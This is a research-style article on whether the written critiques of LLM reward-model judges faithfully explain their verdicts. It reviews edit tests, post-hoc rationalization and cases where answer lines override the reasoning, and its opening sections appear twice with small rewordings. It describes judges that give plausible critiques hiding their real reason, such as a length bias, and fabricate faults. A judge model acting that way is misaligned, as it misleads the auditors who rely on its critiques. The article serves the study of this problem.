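# Faithfulness of Reward-Model Rationales to Their Verdicts

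## What does it mean for a judge's rationale to be faithful to its verdict?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates another model's output so that developers can train that model on the ratings. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning of large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt several times, the reward model rates the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rated answers more likely. A program can often check answers to arithmetic or coding problems, but usually not advice, essays or explanations. For those, the reward model stands in for the people whose preferences the developers want the policy to satisfy.

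Older reward models give only a number. Many newer ones are judges, which are language models prompted or specially trained to evaluate responses. A judge gives a verdict, either a score for one response or a preference between two, and often writes a rationale to explain it. A rationale that names specific faults or merits of the response is called a critique. A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. This is not guaranteed, even though the rationale reads like a record of how the judge decided.

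### From a bare score to a written judgment

A scalar reward model outputs one number and no text. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, describe the common construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and attach a small untrained network, the value head, which turns a question and a response into a score r. They then train it on pairs of responses for which someone has recorded a preference. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into a probability:

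P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73. Training raises the probability of whichever response the annotator chose. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that all the weighing happens in a single pass through the network, and none of it appears in words.

A generative reward model is a judge that developers train to write text and then give a verdict, which serves as the reward for training another model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one that outputs only text. It writes a critique containing a score for each response, by default a whole number from 1 to 10, and an extraction rule pulls out the scores. They call models that produce both a critique and a separate number semi-scalar. Ankner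 and colleagues built a model of this kind, which beat classic reward models on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, by 4.65 percentage points at the smaller of two sizes and 5.84 at the larger. Writing first seems to help a judge reach the right verdict, but this doesn't show that the writing explains the verdict.

The literature often treats a written rationale as if it were a faithful one. Ye and colleagues credit their judge with "natural interpretability" because it writes rationales. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) say in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that critique-based models expose the rationale behind each judgment. An earlier survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), says that explanations let users understand how the judge decides. These claims hold only if the rationales are faithful.

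### One judgment, followed through

In an invented example, a user asks why the Earth has seasons. Response A correctly explains in four paragraphs that the Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight in its own summer. Response B says in two sentences that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes over the year and that summer comes when the Earth is closest. The developer gives the judge the question and both responses and asks it to compare them, give its reasons and end with a letter. The judge writes that Response B wrongly attributes the seasons to distance from the Sun and that Response A correctly explains the tilt, then ends with the letter A.

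Software then converts the letter into a reward, in the simplest scheme 1 for Response A and 0 for Response B. Other schemes give finer-grained rewards. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the verdict token. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion in a weighted checklist as true or false, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. In all these schemes, the critique can affect the policy's reward only by influencing the verdict.

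The judge's own training often has the same gap. In outcome-only training, developers reward the judge for a correct verdict regardless of its critique, whereas a process reward depends on the quality of the critique.

### Faithful, plausible, true, and what an expert would have said

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Most later work relies on this distinction. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous, using the example of a court that uses a model to predict whether an offender will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the human judge will act on it.

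Readers easily mistake a critique for a faithful one when its claims about the responses are true or its reasons match those a human expert would give. In the invented seasons example, suppose that the judge prefers Response A because it is longer. This is realistic, since Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained on a dataset where most of the preferred answers are long will probably favour verbose answers. The critique about distance and tilt is then unfaithful because it leaves out the real reason for the verdict, even though it is true, convincing and just what an astronomer would write.

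The other rows of the table keep the verdict, A, and change the critique so that only one property survives.

| Critique the judge writes | What produced the verdict | Faithful | Plausible | True | Matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wrongly blames distance from the Sun; A explains the tilt | A's length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B misspells "distance" (it does not) | The judge's misreading of that word | Yes | No | No | No |
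| B gives the tilt as 32 degrees (it gives no figure) | A's length | No | Yes, to a reader who does not check B | No | No |
| B uses the present tense | A's length | No | No | Yes | No |
| B never mentions summer (it does; a hurried expert made the same slip) | A's length | No | No, to a reader with B at hand | No | Yes |

The complaint about 32 degrees is a fabricated fault, an error that the critique attributes to a response that doesn't contain it. The misspelling is also a fabricated fault, but that critique is the only faithful one in the table, because the judge's mistake did determine its verdict. A faithful rationale can be very bad, and that kind is the most useful for debugging a judge. Truth and expert agreement are harder to separate, and I had to invent a careless expert to do it.

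## What does it mean for a judge's rationale to be faithful to its verdict?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates another model's output so that developers can train that model on the ratings. Developers usually use reward models in reinforcement learning of large language models. The model in training, called the policy, answers a prompt several times, the reward model rates the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rated answers more likely. A program can often check answers in arithmetic or code. Usually no program can check advice, essays or explanations, so developers use the reward model's ratings in place of ratings from the people whose preferences they want the policy to satisfy.

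Older reward models output only a number. Many newer ones are judges, which are language models prompted or specially trained to evaluate responses. A judge gives a verdict, either a score for one response or a preference between two, and often writes a rationale explaining it. A rationale that names specific faults or merits of the response is called a critique. A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. Nothing guarantees this, even when the rationale reads like a record of how the judge decided.

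### From a bare score to a written judgment

A scalar reward model outputs one number and no text. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, describe the common construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and attach a small untrained network, the value head, which turns a question and a response into a score r. They then train it on pairs of responses for which someone has recorded a preference. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into a probability:

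P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73. Training raises this probability for whichever response the annotator chose. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model does all its weighing in a single pass through the network, and none of it appears in words.

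A generative reward model is a judge trained to write text and then give a verdict, which serves as the training reward for another model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one whose whole output is text. It writes a critique containing a score for each response, by default a whole number from 1 to 10, and an extraction rule pulls out the scores. They call hybrids that produce both a critique and a separate number semi-scalar. Ankner and colleagues built a model of this kind that beat classic reward models on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, by 4.65 percentage points at the smaller of two sizes and 5.84 at the larger. Writing first seems to help a judge reach the right verdict, but this doesn't show whether the writing explains the verdict.

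The literature often assumes that a judge's written rationale explains its verdict, which is true only if the rationale is faithful. Ye and colleagues credit their judge with "natural interpretability" because it writes rationales. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) say in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that critique-based models expose the rationale behind each judgment. An earlier survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), says that explanations let users understand how the judge decides.

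### One judgment, followed through

In an invented example, a user asks why the Earth has seasons. Response A correctly explains in four paragraphs that the planet's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight in its own summer. Response B says in two sentences that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes over the year and that summer comes when the Earth is closest. The developer's prompt gives the judge the question and both responses, and tells it to compare them, give its reasons and end with the letter of the better one. The judge writes that Response B wrongly attributes the seasons to distance from the Sun and that Response A correctly explains the tilt. Then it writes the letter A.

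Software then converts the letter into a reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for Response A and 0 for Response B. Other schemes give finer-grained rewards. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes judges whose reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the verdict token. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion in a weighted checklist as true or false, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. In each of these schemes, the critique can affect the policy only by influencing the verdict.

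The judge's own training often has the same gap. In outcome-only training, developers reward the judge only for a correct verdict, whereas a process reward is based on the quality of the critique.

### Faithful, plausible, true, and what an expert would have said

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, and much later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a court that uses a model to predict whether an offender will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the human judge believes it and acts on it.

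Readers may also easily mistake a critique for a faithful one because its claims about the responses are true, or because its reasons match those a human expert gives. Suppose that the judge in an invented example prefers Response A because it is longer. This is a realistic cause, since Ye and colleagues warn that when most of the preferred answers in a dataset are long, the resulting model will probably favour verbose answers. The critique about distance and tilt is then true, convincing, and just what an astronomer would write, but it is unfaithful because the verdict was caused by length.

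The remaining rows of this table keep the verdict, A, and change the critique so that only one property survives.

| Critique the judge writes | What produced the verdict | Faithful | Plausible | True | Matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wrongly blames distance from the Sun; A explains the tilt | A's length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B misspells "distance" (it does not) | The judge's misreading of that word | Yes | No | No | No |
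| B gives the tilt as 32 degrees (it gives no figure) | A's length | No | Yes, to a reader who does not check B | No | No |
| B uses the present tense | A's length | No | No | Yes | No |
| B never mentions summer (it does, but a hurried expert made the same slip) | A's length | No | No, to a reader with B at hand | No | Yes |

The complaint about 32 degrees is a fabricated fault, an error that a critique attributes to a response that doesn't contain it. The misspelling is also a fabricated fault, but the critique that reports it is the only faithful one in the table, because the judge's mistake determined its verdict. A faithful rationale can be a very bad one and still be more useful for debugging the judge than an unfaithful one. Truth and expert agreement are harder to distinguish, because they differ only where the expert is wrong.

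*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial example. A judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and picks the better one. Its critique calls both answers factually correct and praises the winner's structure, but the human critic had marked the loser down for historical inaccuracies. The verdict is right and the critique contains a falsehood, yet we can't tell from the two critiques whether the judge's is unfaithful, because the judge may well have decided on structure.

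Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept out of any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though they had nothing to do with how the model worked. Yet, as Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) observe in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, assessments of judges' explanations typically rest on whether people find them reasonable.

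Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. In an edit test, researchers alter the critique, have the judge give its verdict again and record whether the verdict changes. Researchers can also plant a cue, a detail irrelevant to quality such as an author label, and check whether the rationale mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) manipulates metadata labels in this way.

Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts. Critiques suit a graded measure because they contain separable claims. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a prompt that breaks a critique into single evaluative claims, including vague praise and unsupported assertions. For example, only two of a critique's five claims might have affected the verdict.

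### Why the order of writing matters

A language model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. If the judge writes its verdict, such as the letter A, before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have caused the verdict because they did not exist yet. If the judge writes its critique first, the critique can influence the verdict because it is part of the context. Terentowicz and colleagues write this second case as s ~ M(s | x, y, c, E), where the judge M draws the score s given the source text x, the text under evaluation y, the criterion c and the list of errors E that it has just written.

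A judge's verdict need not depend on the critique written before it. The two responses are also in the context, and they may already be enough to fix the verdict before the critique begins. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that when step-by-step reasoning comes before an answer, this does not show that the reasoning caused the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the model has determined before it starts to reason. A rationale that a judge writes to justify a verdict settled on other grounds is a post-hoc rationalization.

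Judges can write a rationale for a verdict they have been given. To make training data, Ye and colleagues told a model which of two answers was better and had it write a judgment in the usual format, once with the correct hint and once with the wrong one. Liu and colleagues used hints to get correct judgments on hard cases, and found that the output sometimes bypassed the critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

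Lanham and colleagues point out that a post-hoc rationale can be faithful and that a rationale that influences the verdict can be unfaithful. Suppose a judge compares the two accounts of the seasons internally, writes A, and then reports that comparison accurately. The report gives the reasons that produced the verdict, even though writing it had no effect on the verdict. Conversely, a long string of complaints about Response B might sway the judge through its length or harsh tone, whatever the complaints are, so the rationale would drive the verdict but misdescribe the reason for it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a separate category, spurious reasoning chains, for steps that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

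The hardest case lies between faithful and unfaithful. A judge that prefers long answers might look for faults only in the short one, list them, and base its verdict on the list. Editing the list would change the verdict, so the stated reasons did produce it. But the judge's preference for length determined which faults it listed, and the critique never mentions length. On a graded view, the critique is partially faithful, but it doesn't help an auditor detect the length preference.

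Experiments show that a judge's score can depend on whether it writes its reasons before or after the score. *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) had several GPT models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave a mean of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. A later version showed almost no gap, with means of 7.54 and 7.69. The first result shows that writing something beforehand can shift a score, but not that the particular reasons shifted it, since the different output format could have caused part of the change. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation entirely, all judges became less consistent on easy comparisons, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly on hard ones.

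Zhang and colleagues compared critique-first and verdict-first judges during training, using a separate model to check whether each critique logically supported its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict passed more often in seven of eight settings, even though they could not have caused it. This makes sense, since a judge that has already given its verdict can fit the critique to it, and it means that agreement between critique and verdict does not measure faithfulness. Verdict-first judges also produced the best-performing policies in 12 of 16 settings, though many of the margins were small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique may lead it to a wrong verdict. If they are right, a developer who selects only for performance has a reason to prevent the critique from influencing the verdict.

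All this assumes we know which token is the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges open with one letter and then reason their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. In those cases, software that reads the opening letter records a verdict written before the critique, which the critique cannot have influenced, while software that reads the final letter records one the critique may have changed.

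### The reasoning before the critique

Many current judges are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the reply that the user sees. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, each judge returns a verdict and an explanation, and the experimenters separately vary how much the judge reasons beforehand. The critique is then only the last part of a longer text. Wang and colleagues state that the "process" they evaluate is the critique at the end of the chain, not the full reasoning.

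Hidden reasoning limits what anyone can infer from the order of critique and verdict. A critique may come before the verdict in the visible reply but after a decision that the judge reached in its hidden reasoning. In the seasons case, the judge might focus on the long answer's thoroughness and choose it in its hidden reasoning, then discuss only the tilt of the axis in its visible critique. Access to the hidden reasoning doesn't settle whether the rationale is faithful, because that reasoning is also text the model wrote, and the same question applies to it.

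### What the policy learns

The policy learns from the judge's numerical score. If the critique produced that score, people can read the critiques to learn what behaviour the training encourages, which is a large part of the appeal of written critiques for human auditing. Otherwise, the critiques describe a different reward from the one used in training.

Suppose the judge that always prefers the longer answer makes 1,000 comparisons, and the longer answer is also the more accurate one in 800 of them. In those 800, its critiques can truthfully cite accuracy. In the other 200, it picks the longer, less accurate answer and praises that answer's thoroughness or tone. An auditor who samples the critiques will mostly find sound remarks about facts, plus some odd decisions that look like ordinary mistakes, and will reasonably conclude that the reward favours accuracy with some noise. But the longer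 answer gets the higher reward in all 1,000 comparisons, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

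## Does the verdict change when the critique is edited?

Editing a critique and asking the judge for the verdict again gives more direct evidence of what the verdict depends on than only reading critiques, which may never reveal that a judge prefers long answers. In the seasons example, if the complaint about the Earth's distance from the Sun produced the verdict against Response B, deleting that complaint should make the verdict less likely. If the verdict stays the same however the experimenter edits the complaint, the verdict had some other sufficient basis.

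Terentowicz and colleagues ran this experiment, called the edit test, on judges that list errors before giving a score. Most edits left most scores unchanged. This suggests that the critiques are unfaithful but doesn't prove it, because both unchanged and changed scores can have several causes.

### How the test works

The judges in this test score texts that other systems wrote. The judge receives source material x (a news article or a writing prompt), the text to score y, and one criterion c, such as coherence. It lists the errors it finds, and for each one it quotes the passage t, explains the problem e, and assigns a severity a from 1 (a small imperfection) to 5 (a critical issue). It then gives an overall score of Unacceptable, Poor, Fair, Good or Excellent, which the experimenters treat as the numbers 1 to 5. The judge writes a short explanation of the score afterward, so the explanation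 cannot have influenced the score.

Written out, the list is:

E = {(t₁, e₁, a₁), …, (tₙ, eₙ, aₙ)}

The experimenters replace E with an edited list E′ and have the judge M continue from there, which gives a new score s′ to compare with the original score s:

s′ ~ M(s | x, y, c, E′)

To raise every severity by one point, for example, the experimenters set E′ = {(tᵢ, eᵢ, aᵢ + 1)}. They leave the source material, the text and the criterion unchanged. They then report the share of texts for which s′ differs from s, and the average of s′ − s, excluding texts in which the judge found no errors, since there is nothing to edit.

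The experimenters made five types of edit. The first changes only the severity numbers, up or down by one or two points. The second leaves the numbers alone and has a language model rewrite the explanations to sound more or less severe. The third changes both the numbers and the wording. The fourth deletes errors or adds invented ones, each with a randomly chosen passage, a random severity and a model-written explanation. The fifth adds one critical error that covers the whole text, with severity 5 and the fixed explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text on the selected aspect".

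The three judges were the openly available models Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. They scored texts from three datasets. QAGS contains 474 news summaries that people have marked for factual consistency. SummEval contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, which the judges scored for factual consistency, coherence and relevance. HANNA contains 1,056 short stories based on 96 writing prompts, which the judges scored for coherence, relevance and complexity. Before any editing, the judges' scores agreed moderately with human ratings (rank correlations between 0.39 and 0.66).

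### What changed the scores

The table shows how many scores changed after each edit. Each cell gives the unweighted mean over the nine combinations of judge and dataset, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Edit | Milder by 1 | Milder by 2 | Harsher by 1 | Harsher by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers | 17% (12–27) | 31% (21–48) | 23% (13–34) | 43% (21–68) |
| Wording of explanations | 34% (18–50) | 39% (19–59) | 21% (6–37) | 28% (8–60) |
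| Numbers and wording | 52% (36–81) | 66% (43–93) | 41% (25–62) | 56% (26–79) |
| Errors deleted (milder) or added (harsher) | 27% (6–49) | 38% (7–80) | 24% (7–38) | 31% (8–50) |
| One critical error added | | | 44% (19–71) | |

The averages hide large differences between judges. When Nemotron scored stories, making every error milder by two levels in both number and wording changed 93% of its scores, while making them harsher by two levels changed 26%. Deleting two errors changed 80% of Gemma's scores on QAGS but 7% of Nemotron's on HANNA. For each of the three judges, adding the critical error left more than half of all story scores unchanged. When it lowered a high score, the new score was usually still well above the bottom of the scale.

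Some scores also moved in the wrong direction. Deleting errors lowered the score in about 1–3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of judge and criterion. Among summaries that Nemotron had given the top score for factual consistency, reducing all severities by one point lowered the score in about 10% of cases, and reducing them by another point brought it back up.

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the judges often disregard the severity numbers and respond more to how negative or positive the explanations sound. They base this on a plot of the average change in Nemotron's scores, but their data on the share of scores that changed only partly support it. Those data allow 36 comparisons between a rewording and a numerical change of the same size and direction, and rewording changed more scores in 22 of them. It did so in 15 of the 18 comparisons where the edits made errors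 milder, but in only 7 of the 18 where they made errors harsher. Nemotron responded more to rewording in 11 of its 12 comparisons, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in 5. When Gemma scored QAGS summaries, raising all severities by two points changed 60% of scores, while the matching rewording changed only 23%. The finding therefore describes Nemotron well, but the other two judges only when the errors become milder.

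Editing only the numbers or only the wording makes the list contradict itself. An error described as trivial may still have a severity of 4, and the judge has to resolve the conflict somehow. Editing both avoids this, and it changed more scores than either edit alone in 35 of the 36 comparisons, which makes it the fairest test of whether the judges use the list at all. Even so, making every error two levels milder in both the numbers and the wording left about a third of scores unchanged.

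### One story, three edits

One HANNA story was written for a prompt about two people who each promise their first-born child to a witch and then have a child together. The story instead follows Agueda, an eight-year-old girl who walks into the forest to find a healer for her dying mother. In judging its coherence, Gemma listed four errors: an abrupt shift from a fire to a pot on the fire, a clunky repeated phrase, a question with no build-up, and dialogue that explains too much. It rated the story Fair.

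| List given back to the judge | Severities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 2, 3, 2 | Fair |
| Numbers and wording harsher by one level | 4, 3, 4, 3 | Poor |
| Numbers and wording harsher by two levels | 5, 4, 5, 4 | Poor |
| Original plus one critical error | 3, 2, 3, 2, 5 | Poor |

The edit that made Gemma's critique harsher also changed its objection, so the lower score that followed is not clear evidence that Gemma passes the test. The original objection was that Agueda's question, whether the healer's brew was an attempt to steal her energy, appears too suddenly. In the harsher version, the objection was that the question "presents a fabricated scenario not supported by the article", although the text is fiction and there is no article. The mistake probably came from the prompt for the rewriting model, which illustrates the levels of severity with comments on news summaries.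 The most severe examples are about invented facts, and the rewriting model seems to have applied those complaints to the story.

Softening the explanations for another story, in which American sailors reach an English harbour, also changed their claims. The softened versions mention an "alien civilization" that does not appear in the story, and they turn a complaint that one sentence contradicts earlier ones into a remark that it offers a slightly different perspective. The judge therefore received different claims about both stories, and some of its apparent sensitivity to tone may be sensitivity to new claims, many of them false.

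The critical error is the clearest example of an unfaithful rationale. Gemma lowered the score from Fair to Poor and cited the lack of clear transitions, the abrupt shifts in focus and the confusing dialogue. Those complaints were already on the list when the score was Fair. The only new item was the claim that the whole text was ruined, which the explanation does not mention. Unless the score changed by chance, that claim changed it, and the explanation would mislead readers about the cause.

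### Why a score might not change

A five-step scale can conceal a real effect. Suppose that, given the original list, a judge has a 10% chance of writing Good, 70% of writing Fair and 20% of writing Poor. After the edit the chances are 5%, 50% and 45%. The edit has more than doubled the chance of Poor, but the most likely label is still Fair, so a test that compares labels will usually record no effect. A finer measure is the expected score, the sum of each score multiplied by its probability:

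E[s] = Σₖ k · P(s = k | x, y, c, E)

In this invented case it falls from 2.9 to 2.6. An experimenter with access to the judge's token probabilities can calculate it without extra sampling. This matters especially for reward models because some training schemes use those probabilities as the reward, so a shift that never changes the label would still change what the policy learns.

Scores at the ends of the scale cause a related problem. A story that already has the lowest score can't get a lower one, so a judge that gives many low scores will seem unaffected by harsher critiques. This might explain some of the gap between Nemotron's 93% and 26% on stories. It cannot explain the results for summaries that had Nemotron's top score for factual consistency, because those scores had the most room to fall. More than 90% of these summaries kept the top score under every harsher edit, including the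 edits that raised both numbers and wording by two levels. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a score can be independent of the list above it.

The result for summaries that scored 4 out of 5 is weaker. After the experimenters reduced the severity of every error by two levels, 74% of these summaries still did not reach 5. But the errors remained in the critique, and a judge could reasonably refuse full marks to a summary with any errors.

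### Following a critique or resisting a false one

Terentowicz and colleagues assume that if a judge's explanations are faithful, changing them should change the score. That would follow if the judge had only the list, but it also has the text, which is y in the formula for s′. Most of the edits make the list less accurate. An invented error is usually false, a severity raised by two points is usually exaggerated, and the critical error is a sweeping claim with no evidence. A careful judge could find that the edited list doesn't match the text and keep its score.

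In the seasons example, Response A gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as 23.4 degrees. Suppose an experimenter edits the critique to state that Response A gives 32 degrees, while the judge can still see the response itself. If the judge now prefers Response B, its verdict depended on the critique, which is what the edit test looks for, but it has also accepted a false statement that it could have checked by reading one line. If it still prefers Response A, it has avoided that mistake, but the edit test counts this as a sign of unfaithfulness.

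The critical error changed 71% of Gemma's scores on SummEval and 19% of Nemotron's on HANNA. Gemma may have based its scores on its critiques more than Nemotron did, or it may have been easier to mislead, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. Developers want a judge's verdicts to follow its critiques, so that people can learn from the critiques what the training rewards. They also want the judge to resist false critiques, because otherwise each fault it fabricates will distort the reward.

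One way around the conflict is to edit something the judge ought to follow. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this with rubrics, the written criteria that tell a judge what to look for. The experimenters took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, kept each conversation and response fixed, and had a small language model reverse the meaning of the criterion. A judge has no reason to resist a change in its instructions, so its verdict should have reversed too. It did so in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with responses from LLaMA. The experimenters checked the small model's rewrites by hand only qualitatively, so some of the failures may come from badly reversed criteria. Even allowing generously for this, the result suggests that judges often keep a verdict for reasons unrelated to careful checking. Some of the unchanged scores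 in the edit test probably have the same cause.

Another approach is to examine how the model responds to the edit as well as its final answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and code. For each problem, they had a strong model write a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Another model then recorded which answer each part of the output supported.

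The measure has two conditions. The output must be consistent, which means that whenever it switches answers, it has to identify what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. The inserted argument must also have an effect, so that either the later reasoning or the final answer supports something different from what the model said without the insertion. The consistency condition separates cases where the model points out the flaw and explains why its answer changed from cases where the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. About half of the outputs (49.7%) failed the measure, mostly because they were inconsistent after the insertion.

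Requiring both conditions still penalizes a model for resisting an inserted flaw. Under the paper's definitions, a model that openly identifies the flaw, returns to its original reasoning and gives its original answer is consistent but fails because the insertion had no effect. An experimenter who wants to treat open correction as good behaviour has to report the conditions separately.

The distinction between open and silent correction is useful for judges because the edit test of Terentowicz and colleagues doesn't allow open correction. The score comes immediately after the error list, so a judge that rejects the third complaint can't write an objection before scoring. It can only follow the list or silently depart from it. Letting the judge write a few sentences between the edited list and the score would show how often it detects the edit. An unchanged score would then count as resistance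 if the judge had explicitly objected, and would remain suspicious otherwise.

The conflict becomes more serious if developers try to make critiques more influential by training on the edit test, rewarding a model whenever an injected mistake changes its answer. *CRoS*, a 2026 preprint on training models to reason faithfully, reports that models trained with this reward explored less and corrected themselves less, as measured partly by how often they used words such as "wait" and "actually". It suggests that the models may have become more sensitive to errors without relying more on their reasoning. A judge trained in the same way could score highly on the edit test by learning never to doubt its own critique.

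### Why a score might change

The simplest reason is chance, since a judge that samples its score will sometimes score the same list differently. Terentowicz and colleagues do not report having the judges rescore any unedited list, so there is no baseline to subtract. About 10% of the scores in the top group fell when the errors became milder, which could roughly indicate how unstable the judges are under small changes to their input.

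Many critiques also state the verdict, ending with a sentence such as "Overall, Response A is better" before the judge writes the letter A. If the experimenter rewrites the critique to favour Response B, including that last sentence, the verdict might change only because the judge copied the new conclusion without using the reasons given.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found this problem in studies of step-by-step reasoning. In these studies, researchers such as Lanham and colleagues corrupt some of the steps in a written solution, have a model answer, and treat the steps whose corruption lowers accuracy as the ones the model relied on. Garcia applied this method to grade-school mathematics problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". With Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, corrupting the last third of the solution reduced accuracy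 from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. An experimenter would normally conclude that the model relied on the last steps.

Garcia then removed the answer line and left the reasoning as it was. The same corruption now reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76. (The paper gives the sample for the 76-point drop as 100 problems in one place and 300 in another.) The steps that appeared important were in a different place when the format changed. In a separate set of 60 problems, whose solutions did not restate the answer at the end, corrupting the first third of the solution reduced the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%.

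A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line independently, with 300 problems in each condition. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct reasoning | Corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer line | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong answer line | 40% | 2% |

A correct final answer line almost completely made up for bad reasoning, but good reasoning only partly made up for a wrong answer line. When the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy from 2% to 40%. An 8-billion-parameter model from the next Qwen generation showed a similar pattern, with 35% accuracy when correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer line and 99% when corrupted reasoning was followed by a correct one.

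Position mattered as well as content. On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question. The effect also appeared when Qwen 2.5-3B read solutions it had written itself (69%, against 63% for solutions from the dataset), and on commonsense questions with answers in words (76%). These two results make the problem more relevant to judges, which read their own critiques and mostly deal with prose. Garcia also found that the models rarely had the answer after the first step of writing, so the answer line did not simply record an early decision.

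The effect was weaker in larger models. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, three 7-billion-parameter models followed the last line 98–100% of the time, compared with 30% for the 14-billion Phi-4 and 1% for the 32-billion Qwen 2.5. Garcia's paper is also a single-author preprint and did not test judges. Two of the three judges in the edit test were larger than any model Garcia tested, and the third, at 27 billion parameters, was close to the size at which the effect nearly disappeared.

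The format of the error lists also gives some protection against copying. The lists contain no overall conclusion before the score, and the judge has to turn severity numbers, where 5 is the worst, into words such as Fair and Poor. The only thing it could perhaps copy directly is the critical error, which is close to a verdict on the whole text, and the judges often disregarded it. Copying is therefore a poor explanation for the results of Terentowicz and colleagues. It is a much greater danger in tests of pairwise judges, especially small ones, whose critiques end by naming the winner.

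### Controls for an edit test

Garcia recommends that experimenters running corruption studies measure how well the model does with the question alone, record where in the text the answer appears, and corrupt every part of the reasoning in turn. All three checks also apply to judges, with some adjustment.

The equivalent of the question-only check is to have the judge give its verdict without a critique. Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% of Garcia's mathematics problems right without the solution and 97% with it, so it needed the solution. A judge, however, may be able to reach its verdict from the responses alone. If it gives the same verdict on a pair with and without a critique, editing the critique will probably have little effect. This shows that the critique was unnecessary, but not which of its reasons the judge would use if it needed them. Experimenters should therefore report these pairs separately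 from those where writing a critique changes the verdict.

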